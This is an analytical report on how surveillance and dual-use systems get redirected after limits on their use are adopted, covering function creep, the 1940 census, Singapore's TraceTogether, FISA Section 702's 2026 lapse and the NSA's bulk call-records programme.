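# Redirecting dual-use and surveillance systems after limits on their use are adopted

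## What it means to redirect a capability after its use has been limited

Governments and companies often limit how a technical system may be used without removing the system. A city might keep its traffic cameras but forbid the police to watch through them, and an AI company may sell access to a model on terms that exclude certain customers or tasks. These limits are easier to agree on than dismantling the system, because everybody keeps its benefits, but they leave in place much of what the forbidden use would need. How long such limits last and what ends them are old questions in surveillance and arms control, but fairly new ones in AI.

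Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho, gave the best-known version of this worry on the television programme *Meet the Press* in August 1975, while he was chairing a Senate investigation of the American intelligence agencies. He was discussing the government's ability to intercept messages sent through the air, and he plainly meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which did the intercepting, though he did not name it. *Church Committee Findings*, from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), quotes his warning that this capability "could be turned around on the American people", who would then have "no place to hide".

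Church's committee found that the agencies had spied on protesters and political opponents, but Church also warned about future abuse. He granted that the United States needed the capability to watch its enemies abroad, but said that if a dictator ever took charge, the equipment would work just as well at home, and by then resistance would be hopeless. The National Constitution Center's *Looking back at the Church Committee* quotes his colleague Walter Mondale asking at the hearings whether some future "President 'A'" could use the NSA to "chill and interrupt political dissent". Church wanted the agencies to work within the law and under proper supervision, but he did not propose scrapping the equipment. His proposal limited only how the equipment was used, and a dictator would presumably ignore those limits.

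In this report, *infrastructure* means the lasting part of a capability: equipment, data, software and trained models, along with the staff and routines needed to run them. A *use limit* is a rule that forbids certain uses of a system but leaves the system in place. A *capacity limit* is a rule that removes, caps or prevents the system itself. *Redirecting*, or repurposing, means turning an existing system to a use that the governing rule excluded or its drafters did not foresee. An operator can sometimes redirect a system without breaking any rule, because a rule written for one generation of software may not cover what the next can do. Much of the infrastructure in question is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both permitted and forbidden ones.

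### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology law have mostly discussed redirecting under the name "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

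The definition is easiest to read from the end. The *proper activity* of a system is what the system is for, which somebody must settle before anyone can object to a departure from it. *Data-processing system* limits the definition to databases, camera networks and the like. A tractor factory that switches to tanks has redirected its machinery, but Koops's term does not cover it. *Transformative* means a change of kind, as when divorce lawyers start to consult a toll database, rather than just growth in the database's size. *Imperceptibly* means that people have trouble seeing the change while it happens, because it looks like more of the same. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people get used to small intrusions and then resigned to them, which may be one reason they have this trouble, and that privacy law's thresholds move as well because they are based on what people expect.

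Koops uses the remaining phrase, *therewith contestable*, to separate function creep from innovation, which also gives systems new functions. In function creep, nobody has properly acknowledged that the change is transformative, so the discussion it called for has not taken place. Calling a change function creep is a belated demand for that discussion.

Koops places the concept among several older ideas, including ratchet effects and slippery-slope arguments. The most relevant to redirecting is *reverse adaptation*, which Langdon Winner described in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People usually think of a tool as something chosen to serve an end and judged by how well it does so, but Winner thought large technical systems seldom work this way. A big system depends on many things outside itself, so the organisation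 that runs it plans ahead and extends its control over them. The original purpose may then become an obstacle to the system's growth, and new purposes that suit the equipment replace it. Winner was also scornful of debates about use and misuse in general. He argued that by the time anyone raises the question of use, the people who built the system have already settled most of what matters about it. If he is right, this counts against use limits in general, since they apply at a stage he considered too late.

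The phrase "surveillance creep" has a separate source. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) cites the sociologist Gary Marx's 1988 book on undercover policing for the picture of creep as steady, hard-to-perceive and possibly harmful changes in surveillance. In *The Surveillance Society* (1985), Marx had surveyed hidden cameras, electronic "sniffers" and informers' hotlines, and come close to Church's argument that the same devices would be used against dissenters and minorities under a different government and with a less tolerant public. Unlike Church, he added that inefficiency had long protected liberty without anyone planning it, because no agency could retrieve and combine so much data, and that computers were removing this protection. In the terms above, inefficiency had been a capacity limit that could disappear without anyone repealing it.

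The sharpest objection to all this comes from Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. He writes that face recognition and other algorithmic systems are "built to be repurposed". A company that installs a system to control who enters its premises can soon use it to track attendance or check who is wearing a mask, and the seller knew this. Function creep, he argues, is therefore normal for such systems. Treating it as an exception implies that somebody had the system under control in the first place, and takes for granted a "purpose" that reflects the interests of whoever could declare it.

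Kornweitz seems right about multi-purpose software. That is a problem for Koops's definition, which depends on there being a proper activity to depart from. The idea of redirecting is less affected because its baseline is a rule, which either excluded the new use or did not, whatever the software was for. Rules can be vague. The European data-protection regulation forbids processing that is incompatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected the data, but Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that security agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle. Legislators can address this vagueness, however, because it is a defect in a particular rule.

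### One camera network, redirected in different ways

Function creep is only one way a limited system comes to serve an excluded use. Suppose a city puts 400 cameras at its junctions to read number plates for a congestion charge. A bylaw forbids every other use and requires the operators to delete the images after a day.

In the second year the council makes an exception for stolen cars, and few people mind. It then adds exceptions for missing children, then for witnesses to serious crimes, and then for drivers with unpaid fines. By the sixth year detectives search the system every morning. Through this function creep, the system has become a police camera network without anyone deciding that the city should have one.

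Suppose instead that a police unit taps the feed in the first month and tells no one. The new use is the same, but this is secret diversion, because the people behind it know what they are doing and hide it. The public debate that Koops wants would not expose it, but an audit or a whistle-blower might.

Treaty breakout requires a second party. Suppose the city lies on a border, and the two neighbouring governments have agreed not to run face recognition on their cameras. One of them gives notice and leaves the agreement, or stops complying, and installs the software. The relevant measure is *breakout time*, the time from the decision to break or leave an agreement to possession of the forbidden capability. Because the cameras are already installed, it could be a matter of weeks.

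Finally, an armed faction takes the city hall and the camera control room. The faction never made a promise about the cameras, so it hasn't broken one. When another party seizes a system, the rule limiting its use may still be formally in effect and may have worked perfectly until the seizure.

Other changes to the network are easily confused with creep. The council might keep the congestion charge as the sole purpose but raise the storage period from a day to ninety days, arguing that the short period hampers enforcement. Markus Naarttijärvi (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, calls this a safeguard rollback, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections around it weaken. He thinks rollbacks deserve more attention than they get, because they are technical and attract little political interest. He also describes a case in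 which the rule stays the same but better technology makes the act it permits far more intrusive, as when a record of the numbers dialled from a landline gives way to a minute-by-minute record of where a phone has been. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) adds drift within an unchanged purpose. The camera office might go on collecting the charge but gradually shift most of its effort from billing drivers to finding evaders. Rollbacks and drift need not amount to redirecting, though a ninety-day archive is of more interest to a detective than a one-day archive.

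### The argument that use limits do not last

Church's warning and the literature on creep suggest a general argument with four premises:

1. Infrastructure outlasts the policy under which people built it.
2. Redirecting infrastructure costs less than building it anew.
3. People can undo or avoid a rule faster than they can dismantle a system.
4. Someone with access to the system will eventually have a motive to redirect it.

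The conclusion is that use limits are less durable than capacity limits. Any of the premises can be false, and the argument is stronger in some cases than in others.

The first premise is the safest, because cameras, cables and trained staff normally stay for years, while the councillors who promised to use them only for traffic may be out of office after one election. The premise is weaker where a system depends on constant resupply, or where operators actually delete the data on schedule and leave no archive for a new user to inherit.

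The second premise depends on *latent capacity*, the part of a forbidden capability that a permitted system already supplies. As a rough model, let *C* be the cost of building the forbidden capability from nothing, *s* the share of that cost which the permitted system already covers, and *R* the legal and political cost of getting round the rule. Under a use limit, the forbidden capability costs *R* + (1 − *s*)*C*. Under a capacity limit that prevents the system altogether, it costs *R* + *C*, if getting round either rule is equally hard. The capacity limit therefore adds *sC*. If poles, cabling, storage and staff make up nine tenths of the cost of building a face-recognition network, the police would have to pay only the remaining tenth of that cost under the bylaw. If the cameras point at bumpers and cannot resolve a face, *s* is much smaller and the two kinds of limit have nearly the same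 effect. Kornweitz's systems that are "built to be repurposed" have a high *s* for a great many uses at once, but not every system does.

The third premise is that a rule can usually be changed faster than equipment can be removed. A council can amend a bylaw before opponents can get the city's cameras taken down, so the new use begins while they are still objecting. The forbidden use can also be reached while the bylaw stays in force, by going through another legal authority, agency, jurisdiction or supplier. This is called *rerouting*. For example, the police might buy the same plate data from a car-park company. According to *Autonomous Technology*, large technical systems can also influence the legislation and elections that are meant to regulate them, which is another reason to expect rules to give way. An operator with 400 cameras can lobby by pointing to the people it employs and its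 record of solved crimes.

Church, Mondale and Marx all had the fourth premise in mind and pictured a bad ruler, but the motive can be much more ordinary, such as a police chief's wish to reduce burglaries. "Eventually" may mean within a budget cycle or beyond the life of the cameras, depending on how likely a strong enough motive is in any given year. If the chance that someone with access will have one is 5 per cent a year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 33 per cent. These figures are invented, and real years are not independent, because a war or a terrorist attack can give many people a motive at once.

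Capacity limits are rules too, and a later government can repeal them. After a repeal, a city that kept its cameras still has a working network, while a city that removed them has to buy new ones. How much protection removal gives depends on its *irreversibility*, the cost and time needed to restore a capability that has been given up. But removing the cameras also means losing the congestion charge, so even if the conclusion is true, capacity limits are not necessarily the better policy. Church thought the country could not do without the NSA's capability, and many people who accept all four premises would agree with him.

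### Possible, or to be expected?

On a weak reading, the argument says only that redirecting is possible, because a use limit leaves in place means that somebody could turn to the excluded use. Church claimed no more than this. The first three premises are enough to support it, and a limit that has held for fifty years does not refute it. On a stronger reading, redirecting is to be expected, so anyone who agrees to a use limit should plan for it to stop binding. That conclusion requires the fourth premise, with a rate high enough to matter over the life of the system.

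Bøge and Lauritsen offer the best argument against accepting the strong reading too easily. They argue that for a surveillance technology to spread, somebody has to bring laws, equipment, officials and the people under surveillance into a new arrangement, which can fall apart or get stuck. They reject the view, which they associate with Winner among others, that the technology spreads by its own momentum until something stops it. Winner did deny that the car drives itself, however, and said that the relation between car and driver was more problematic than people suppose. In Bøge and Lauritsen's history of the Danish police DNA database, a local force managed one redirection within months, while another, across borders, was still incomplete five years after its deadline. The same infrastructure was available for both, so latent capacity alone cannot explain the difference.

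A large number of redirection cases cannot by itself establish the strong reading. Historians have little to write about when everyone observes a limit, so the known cases overstate how often limits fail. Undiscovered diversions bias the count the other way. Better evidence would come from how long limits lasted, how much technical work the new use took, and why some attempts at redirection failed.

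### What it takes to undo a commitment

The premise about undoing rules doesn't account for the differences between them. The usual forms of commitment can be ranked by what a party has to do to get out of them.

A pledge is the weakest limit because whoever made it can withdraw it alone, by publishing a new text, and suffers only a loss of reputation. An executive order is law while it stands, but it is also easy to withdraw. When President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order after the Senate investigation, Church objected that any later president could set the ban aside with another order.

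One party to a contract cannot get out of a limit without the other's consent unless it pays for a breach or waits for the contract to expire. But the two can agree in private to amend the contract, and the people the limit protects are often not party to it. The camera company and the police can therefore change a limit in their contract if they both want to.

A government generally needs a legislative majority and a public procedure to repeal a statute, and the procedure gives opponents time to organise. But a legislature can also write exceptions or an expiry date into the statute from the start, which makes repeal unnecessary.

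Treaties come last, as the hardest limits to reverse, because other states have a stake in them and can retaliate. Amending a treaty requires the other parties' agreement, but leaving one often requires only notice and a waiting period, and in some countries the head of government can give notice without a vote. In those countries, leaving a treaty may be legally easier than repealing a statute, and the main restraint on the government is the reaction it expects from other states.

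The ranking covers only the promises, not the systems that remain in place under them. If a company merely pledges to take down its cameras and then does so, the next user faces a bigger obstacle than if two governments sign a treaty on how to use theirs. A higher rank also gives little protection against rerouting, since someone who buys the data elsewhere doesn't need to undo the commitment.

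## Rules that are suspended, amended or left to expire

The simplest way to escape a limit on use is to change the rule. A legislature can suspend it, add exceptions, or let it expire if it has an end date. The third premise of the argument above is that such changes usually happen faster than anyone can dismantle the underlying system. The American census of 1940, Singapore's contact-tracing programme and an American surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026 only partly support that premise.

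### The 1940 census

The 1940 census gave the US Census Bureau a record of who lived in each household in the country. A 1929 law restricted its use, and Anderson and Seltzer (2006) quote the main provisions in *Discussion*. The bureau could use the answers only for the statistical purposes for which people had supplied them, could publish nothing that identified a person, and could let only its sworn employees see individual returns. The law also barred anyone from using the information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it described.

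At first the census staff followed the rule and refused when the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked for the records of people it was investigating. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment that would have given them access to individual census returns. Austin, the census director, led the bureau's opposition. The sponsors dropped the amendment early in 1940 because it threatened the response rate of the coming census and looked unwise in an election year.

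Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days his successor, J. C. Capt, was working on a similar bill, which passed the Senate but stalled in the House. Four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the rule, but that also failed. When the budget director refused to put the repeal into the administration's war-powers bill, Capt arranged for an amendment in the House Judiciary Committee. The amendment became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942. Anderson and Seltzer explain in a separate study that the section set aside the confidentiality provisions and let the Commerce Secretary release individual records.

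Repeal came more than two years after the first draft but less than four months after Pearl Harbor. The rule had survived several attempts to remove it, but it depended on a director willing to defend it and on a country at peace. Anderson and Seltzer stress that the pressure for repeal came from the Roosevelt administration, particularly the bureau's own leadership, and that Congress only went along. The FBI had wanted the data for its investigations but did not favour using it to remove Japanese Americans en masse. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, thought that nobody had made the case for the removal.

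Some of that use needed no new law. In January 1942 Capt and his advisory committee were already discussing the release of counts of Japanese Americans to military intelligence, broken down by census tract (a small district within a city). The bureau also produced counts by city block, which, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, alerted officials to Japanese American neighbourhoods in seven states. On 21 March, six days before the Act, Capt telegraphed the statistician he had assigned to help the army, telling him not to let "old Bureau habits" hamper him.

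Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, told the Los Angeles news site LAist that these tables showed which blocks to go to but revealed nobody's identity. On his reading, the old rule allowed them. The clause about detriment casts doubt on this reading, because a table that leads soldiers to a block of Japanese American homes surely works to the detriment of the people living there, unless the clause protected only people named in the data. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", meaning counts for areas small enough that officials can use them to find a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law has usually protected individual records but not counts, so meso data have usually been unprotected.

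The Census Bureau needed the Second War Powers Act to disclose names legally. In August 1943, while investigating threats against the president, the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* traces the request to a man overheard on a train of internees urging Roosevelt's killing. The bureau supplied the list, which included people's employers. It is unclear whether the Secret Service then watched anyone on it. The bureau kept no record of the disclosure, so Seltzer and Anderson had to reconstruct the episode from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, which took until 2007.

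Neither use required much technical work, because the bureau already had the answers on file and only had to recount them by smaller areas or pick out the entries for one city.

Census confidentiality was restored in stages. The wartime provision expired in 1947, so no repeal vote was needed. According to Anderson, Congress did not remove most of the other authority to release individual records until 1976. Confidentiality still did not cover counts for small areas. In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables from the 2000 census showing people of Arab ancestry by five-digit postal code. The department said it wanted the tables to help it choose languages for airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer call patently absurd.

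### TraceTogether

In Singapore the rule had never existed in law, so it did not need changing. TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a small token, recorded which other users a person had been near so that health officials could trace the contacts of anyone with Covid-19. Unlike decentralised contact-tracing systems, it gave the government those records once a user submitted them.

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Other ministers said the same in the following months. The government wanted as many people as possible to join and made take-up of at least 70 per cent a condition for the next phase of reopening. Singh (2021), then leader of the opposition, told Parliament that take-up had hovered around 50 per cent in early December and reportedly reached the threshold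 on 21 December.

Two weeks later, on 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Answering for the Home Affairs ministry in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) said they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code empowered them to obtain any data for a criminal investigation. By then 78 per cent of residents were taking part, according to the news site Mothership (2021). CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the same power covered SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and a tracing device for migrant workers.

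Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had not considered the relevant section of the Code when he gave his assurance. This is believable, and it explains why the assurance offered so little protection. A general power to demand data covers every database that no statute exempts, including databases nobody had imagined when legislators wrote the power, and a minister's statement does not create an exemption. The police could therefore have demanded the records from the day the government held them, without anyone having to repeal a rule or write new software.

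The government responded quickly. In a statement on the digital ministry's website on 8 January, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), it admitted that it had erred in not saying that the Code applied, and promised legislation. On 1 February it introduced an urgent bill that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. This protected the data less than the public had been told in June 2020, but more than the existing law, under which the police could seek it in any criminal investigation. Balakrishnan took responsibility for the mistake but defended the exceptions. TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) quotes him as saying that it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work. The motive for redirecting the data was the ordinary wish to solve serious crimes.

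Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* suggests that the promise might have raised take-up. But the government was also handing out tokens and holding back the reopening at the time, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the promise. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition speaker asked why nobody in the government had corrected the ministers for all those months. An official who knew the Code would have seen the conflict at once, but had no duty to speak up and may have had good reason not to. The later deletion of the data protects people in another way, because the police cannot demand a record that nobody holds.

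### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) permits surveillance but also limits it. The original 1978 act generally requires the government to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for individual court orders when the target is a foreigner abroad.

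The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how the arrangement runs in yearly cycles. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle information about Americans and search what they collect. If the court approves it, the certification lasts up to a year, and the government can issue directives requiring phone, email and internet companies to help.

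The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They may not target Americans, but they collect messages that targets send to people in the United States. The FBI and other agencies then search the collected messages for particular Americans, without a warrant. The searches require no new equipment, only an American's phone number or email address as a search term. This is a milder version of what Church feared in 1975, because equipment pointed abroad supplies Americans' messages to the domestic police.

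Whether such a search counts as redirecting depends on which rule is taken as the starting point. Goitein (2026), who directs the national-security programme of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, testified that searching for Americans runs against the original intent of the law and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The opposing argument is that the collection was lawful and the government may read what it lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the searches to an FBI agent looking up a suspect's tax returns, and adds that the surveillance court has held four times that a search is not a separate constitutional event. In February 2025, a federal district court in New York became the first court to disagree. That case, *Hasbajrami*, was under appeal in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

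The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer files a return knowing that the government will read it, whereas an American who emails a cousin abroad doesn't know that the cousin is a target. But the law allowed searches, so an agent who follows the approved procedures has not broken a use limit. Other searches clearly fell outside the rules. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

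Congress responded to these abuses in 2024, when it renewed the law for two years with 56 changes. The renewal tightened the rules on searches by writing the FBI's internal approval procedures into the statute, but it loosened the rules on collection by widening the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Goitein called the new range "dizzying", while the Justice Department told an oversight board that it was using the new definition only for services that a court ruling had unexpectedly excluded.

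By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law does not explain the whole drop, because the number had already fallen to about 57,000 in 2023, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The count is also incomplete, because agents could filter results to show particular people in contact with a target, and the FBI did not originally record this as a search. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters of this kind but approved another year of collection. The ruling remained secret, and two senators complained in October that the administration had missed the legal deadline for releasing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

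### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has had an end date since 2008, and until 2026 Congress had always renewed it in time. The 2024 renewal ran out on 20 April 2026. Privacy-minded Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking longer extensions that lacked a warrant requirement, so Congress extended the law by ten days and then by about six weeks. In April the House also passed a bill renewing the law to 2029, but attached an unrelated ban on a central-bank digital currency, and the Senate later refused to take up the bill.

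A compromise still seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the law for years refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's pick. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008.

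Collection continued because, under the 2008 law, any order, authorisation or directive in force at the time of repeal lasts until its own expiry date. The court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) calculates that they run until March 2027, nine months after the statute ended. A company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that obeys keeps its protection from lawsuits. Yahoo refused in 2008, when the predecessor of Section 702 had lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply. Congress has since strengthened the clause that keeps existing directives in force.

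The outcome after March is less certain. The Congressional Research Service expects that, if Congress does nothing, the government will need individual orders for most targets once the certifications run out. Goitein argues that merely applying for new certifications would extend the old ones until the court rules. The surveillance could therefore continue for more than nine months after its statute ended, although a court might well be unwilling to renew certifications under a repealed law.

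From June to 4 December 2026, Congress debated the law but did not restore it. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore it before the newly elected Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the new Democratic majority to pass "a very different 702". Trump said he would oppose renewal unless it came with his elections bill.

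### What expiry dates achieve

An expiry date can strengthen or weaken protection, depending on which rule expires. In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality only for a limited time, so the protection returned without further action. Section 702 is also a permission with an expiry date, and once its last certification ends, the stricter 1978 procedure applies again. If a limit on use had an expiry date, the limit would lapse unless its supporters could win a majority to renew it.

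The main benefit of an expiry date is that supporters of a power need votes to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would need votes to change it. Opponents of warrantless searches have never had enough support to pass a warrant requirement, but in 2026 they had enough to block an extension. Earlier deadlines gave them leverage for smaller changes, including those of 2024. Supporters of surveillance can also use a deadline. They warned in the spring that intelligence would "go dark". Demand Progress' *Memo* (2026), written by a group campaigning for the warrant requirement, replied that the deadline would end the statute but not the programme.

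The clause that preserves old certifications makes expiry a poor way to stop surveillance, because the agencies keep both their equipment and their authority for months. But it also makes it easier for legislators to let the law lapse, since nobody can credibly accuse them of cutting off the agencies' intelligence overnight. This makes the expiry date more useful in bargaining. If collection had stopped at midnight on 12 June, more legislators would probably have voted for the extension.

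The agencies have a serious case for continuity. They say that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, and officials credit the programme with helping to thwart terrorist attacks, drug smuggling and ransomware. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post, staff of the oversight board learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that the agencies had averted by searching for Americans. The staff found 98.5 per cent compliance with the new FBI rules, but worried that the reforms had made agents reluctant to run proper searches. Returning to individual orders would also be an enormous change, because the agencies could hardly prepare 350,000 applications with sworn facts about each target, and many people with useful information are not agents of any foreign power.

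Some of this evidence proves less than officials claim. The share of a briefing that draws on a source measures how much the agencies use it, but is little guide to what they could have learned elsewhere. Still, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, made a more modest argument that is hard to dismiss. In KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a public-radio report, he said that the lapse was no "horrific risk", but that Congress had no excuse for accepting a risk it could reduce to zero. For example, a company might refuse a directive and withhold messages while the court considered the matter.

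Events up to November supported the view that the risk was small. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, noted that Jay Clayton, who had replaced Pulte, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would keep complying. His testimony cannot show how much harm a complete halt in collection would do, because the agencies have not yet had one.

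The government can sometimes continue surveillance by other means after the law authorising it expires. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urging him to have the agencies find other ways of collecting intelligence on the same targets. They also urged him to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

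## Rules that stay in force while the use moves around them

The two Senate chairmen who wrote to Rubio in June 2026 were asking the agencies to collect the same intelligence under another authority while the statute stayed lapsed. This is rerouting, and people who want to redirect a system may prefer it to repeal because it needs no vote. *Reinterpretation* needs no vote either. Officials or judges keep the text of a rule but read one of its key words more broadly, so that it permits what it had seemed to forbid. In the city with 400 cameras, a lawyer would be reinterpreting the bylaw if they decided that "collecting the congestion charge" included finding anyone who owed the city money.

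Reinterpreting a rule and rerouting around it both leave its text unchanged, so a citizen who looks it up sees no difference. A court can reject a bad interpretation, and a legislature can define the disputed term more tightly. These remedies do little against rerouting, because there is no misreading to correct and the drafters would have had to foresee every other way of getting the data.

### How the NSA came to hold most Americans' call records

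Until 1978, presidents ordered national-security wiretaps on their own authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) then required a warrant from a new surveillance court. For its first quarter-century, the court approved surveillance of one person, place or device at a time. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, published the fullest public account of how that limit weakened, the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). A leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) describes the early years of that change from inside the agency.

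The NSA wanted *metadata*, which records that a communication took place but not its content. For a phone call, this means the two numbers, the time and the duration. With enough metadata, analysts can do *contact chaining*. They list every number in contact with a suspect's number, then the contacts of those numbers, and call each step a "hop". In 1999 the agency proposed to chain through American numbers while hiding those numbers from its analysts. That December, the Justice Department replied that this still counted as electronic surveillance under FISA, and that the agency could not do it with the numbers of people presumed to be Americans.

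After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked what more the NSA could do, and its director, Michael Hayden, described what FISA prevented. Vice President Cheney's lawyer drafted a presidential authorisation, which President Bush signed on 4 October. It let the NSA collect, without court orders, content and metadata from links that carried communications into and out of the United States. The NSA's letters to phone companies cited the president's constitutional powers. The House intelligence committee had asked for help with amending FISA, but nobody amended it, and the inspector general's office could not establish why. The office was told that officials feared a public debate would reveal their methods.

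The statute bound the agency until the authorisation. In the weeks after the attacks, one phone company noticed odd patterns in its domestic calling records and offered them to the NSA. The NSA declined because it lacked the authority, and suggested the FBI instead.

Once the NSA had the authority, little technical work remained. According to its Office of the Inspector General, the agency could already collect metadata in bulk but had lacked permission to do so where one end of the communication was in the United States. It ordered fifty servers, and a vendor filled the order by diverting a shipment meant for other customers, which arrived under police escort on 13 October. Many of the analysts had already traced chains of calls by hand when they worked on Russian traffic. The programme was fully operational within thirty days. Over five budget years the NSA spent about $146 million of supplementary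 funds on it, with less than $600,000 going to facilities and most of the rest to data. In terms of the earlier model, the existing system already covered a large share of the cost of the forbidden capability.

The NSA also needed the phone companies' cooperation, which they could refuse. Three companies that together gave access to about 81 per cent of international calls agreed within days. Two others eventually declined, one over corporate liability.

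By March 2004, senior Justice Department lawyers had judged part of the programme illegal. emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), a blog post on the leaked draft, quotes the draft's account of what followed. Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk on 19 March, and the NSA stopped a week later. The department and the agency immediately began trying to recreate the authority through a court order. The legal objections inside the government stopped the collection only until later that year, when the surveillance court approved it under a part of FISA written for "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a phone dials.

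### The word "relevant"

The collection of phone records changed in the same way in 2006. After the New York Times revealed the interception of calls and emails in December 2005, the companies that were quietly handing over call records became nervous. The government therefore looked for a way to compel them by court order, and chose FISA's business-records provision.

In 1998, Congress added a business-records provision to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let the FBI obtain records from four kinds of business, such as vehicle-rental firms, if specific facts suggested that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. In 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended the provision to "any tangible things" that the FBI sought for an authorised investigation. In March 2006, after a long public debate about how to limit Section 215, Congress added a requirement that there be reasonable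 grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. Two months later, the government relied on the word "relevant" to request daily delivery of nearly all the call records of certain phone companies.

The government's lawyers conceded that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But they argued that chaining works only on a complete archive, because a missing record can break a chain and nobody knows in advance which records the analysts will need. They concluded that every record was relevant. The argument is somewhat plausible, since an ordinary subpoena in a fraud case also sweeps in many innocent transactions, but it sets no limit on what can be collected. Congress had set a test for the records, and the government applied it to the tool, so any tool that needed enough data would pass. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board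 called the reading circular and unlimited in scope. A contract that permits "any lawful use" of a system has the same weakness, because its scope grows with each new reading of the law.

The government had relied heavily on the court's 2004 decision about internet metadata. But the NSA had taken internet records only from channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest, and the 2006 memorandum did not discuss whether that difference mattered. It also did not address several problems with the statutes. Section 215 provided for records to go to the FBI, but these would go to the NSA, and it did not provide for orders to hand over records that did not exist yet. A separate privacy law barred phone companies from sharing customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise this last problem with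 the court until late 2008.

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006, a day after the date on the memorandum, in a ten-page order that did not explain the law. Collection never paused, and the court renewed its permission about every ninety days. It did not issue an opinion explaining why it thought the collection lawful until August 2013, more than seven years after the first order. No opposing lawyer had taken part. Former judges of the court told the board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual warrants, but that they would have made better decisions about whole programmes if they had heard the other side.

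Congress extended Section 215 twice while the programme ran, but the board rejected the idea that Congress had thereby approved the government's reading. Voters and most legislators could not have learned the reading from the text, and no one publicly mentioned the plan in the spring 2006 debate. In the early years, the secrecy extended even to the NSA's own overseers. When the agency's inspector general asked in December 2003 to see the legal opinion behind the 2001 programme, Cheney's lawyer refused.

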